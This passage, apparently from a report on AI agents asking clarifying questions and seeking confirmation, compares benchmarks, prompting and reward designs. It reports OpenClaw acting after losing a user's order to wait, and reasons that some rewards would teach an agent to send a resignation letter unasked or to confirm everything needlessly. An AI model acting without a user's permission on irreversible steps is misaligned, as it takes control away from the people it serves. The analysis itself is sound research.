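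The same arrangement made Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, ask too much. It asked questions on 87% of the issues, averaging 8.7 questions, while Claude averaged 3.1 on the issues where it asked. Both pairs resolved 69.4% of the issues. The choice of model affects how many questions a user has to answer, even when the surrounding software is identical.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach and ordinary prompting both often miss necessary questions. CONTRA looks for a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 than the methods it was compared with on each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

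Other methods try to state explicitly why the agent is unsure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* uses a prompt that separates confidence in the next action from uncertainty about the request. For example, an agent may know how to book a room but not which town the user means. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, makes a similar distinction for each input to a tool, such as the city in a hotel search.

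The CIGAsk paper is more pessimistic about prompting, saying that it leads models either to ask about every query or to ask vague questions. But the model asked every time under a prompt that told it to ask first, so this result is little evidence of what a model would choose. When a second prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of clear queries and only 33% of ambiguous ones. That is a failure of judgment, though in a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

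*Ask or Assume?* and the large effect of instructions on Codex both suggest that prompting works much better with stronger models. A developer can also revise a prompt in minutes. But trained behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the context window. OpenClaw appears to have lost its user's order to wait from its context window. No experiment described here compares training and prompting on the same current model.

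The latest models do far better on HiL-Bench than the trained Qwen3 model did, but Scale Labs' ranking doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training them to ask questions and how much from greater general ability.

### What the rewards leave out

Simulated users don't get tired or annoyed. HiL-Bench's reward deducts 0.1 points for every irrelevant question, whether it is the first or the tenth. CIGAsk's penalty for asking about a clear query is the same whether the model asks one question or three. A real user might answer two questions carefully and then start clicking the first option. A developer could model this by increasing the penalty with each question, but would need data from real users to set the amounts.

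Real users also give wrong answers, which can change what a model learns. CIGAsk replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model. In a check of eight cases, only one of its replies matched what the user was supposed to want. The model trained with this simulated user asked about just 46% of ambiguous queries, because asking had often failed to help.

These rewards also don't depend on the stakes. A question about a file name can earn as many points as a question about which database to delete. SGP, a method that the CIGAsk researchers use for comparison, has an adjustable penalty for asking, so a developer could make a model more or less likely to interrupt. A fuller reward would also penalize wrong actions in proportion to the harm. That requires training tasks with estimates of harm, which none of the training sets described here includes.

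The largest gap in this research is confirmation. HiL-Bench, CIGAsk, the information-gain clarifier and CLARITI all train agents to ask clarifying questions. OpenAI did train Operator to ask for confirmation, and Microsoft trained Fara-7B to stop before irreversible steps. But published experiments that compare different rewards seem to be much rarer for confirmation than for clarification.

Rewards for clarification don't simply carry over to confirmation, because they reward information and a confirmation may provide almost none. If an agent is 99.9% sure the user wants to send the resignation letter, CIGAsk's formula would give it about 0.0003 points for getting a yes. Because the request is also clear, the agent would receive a 0.3-point penalty for asking. An agent trained this way would learn to send the letter without asking.

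A developer could add a separate reward for getting permission, using a written rule to label the actions that require it. Software can easily check whether the agent followed the rule, but as with questions, the rewards need to be balanced with penalties. If an agent gains points for confirming deletions and payments but loses none for needless requests, it will learn to confirm everything.
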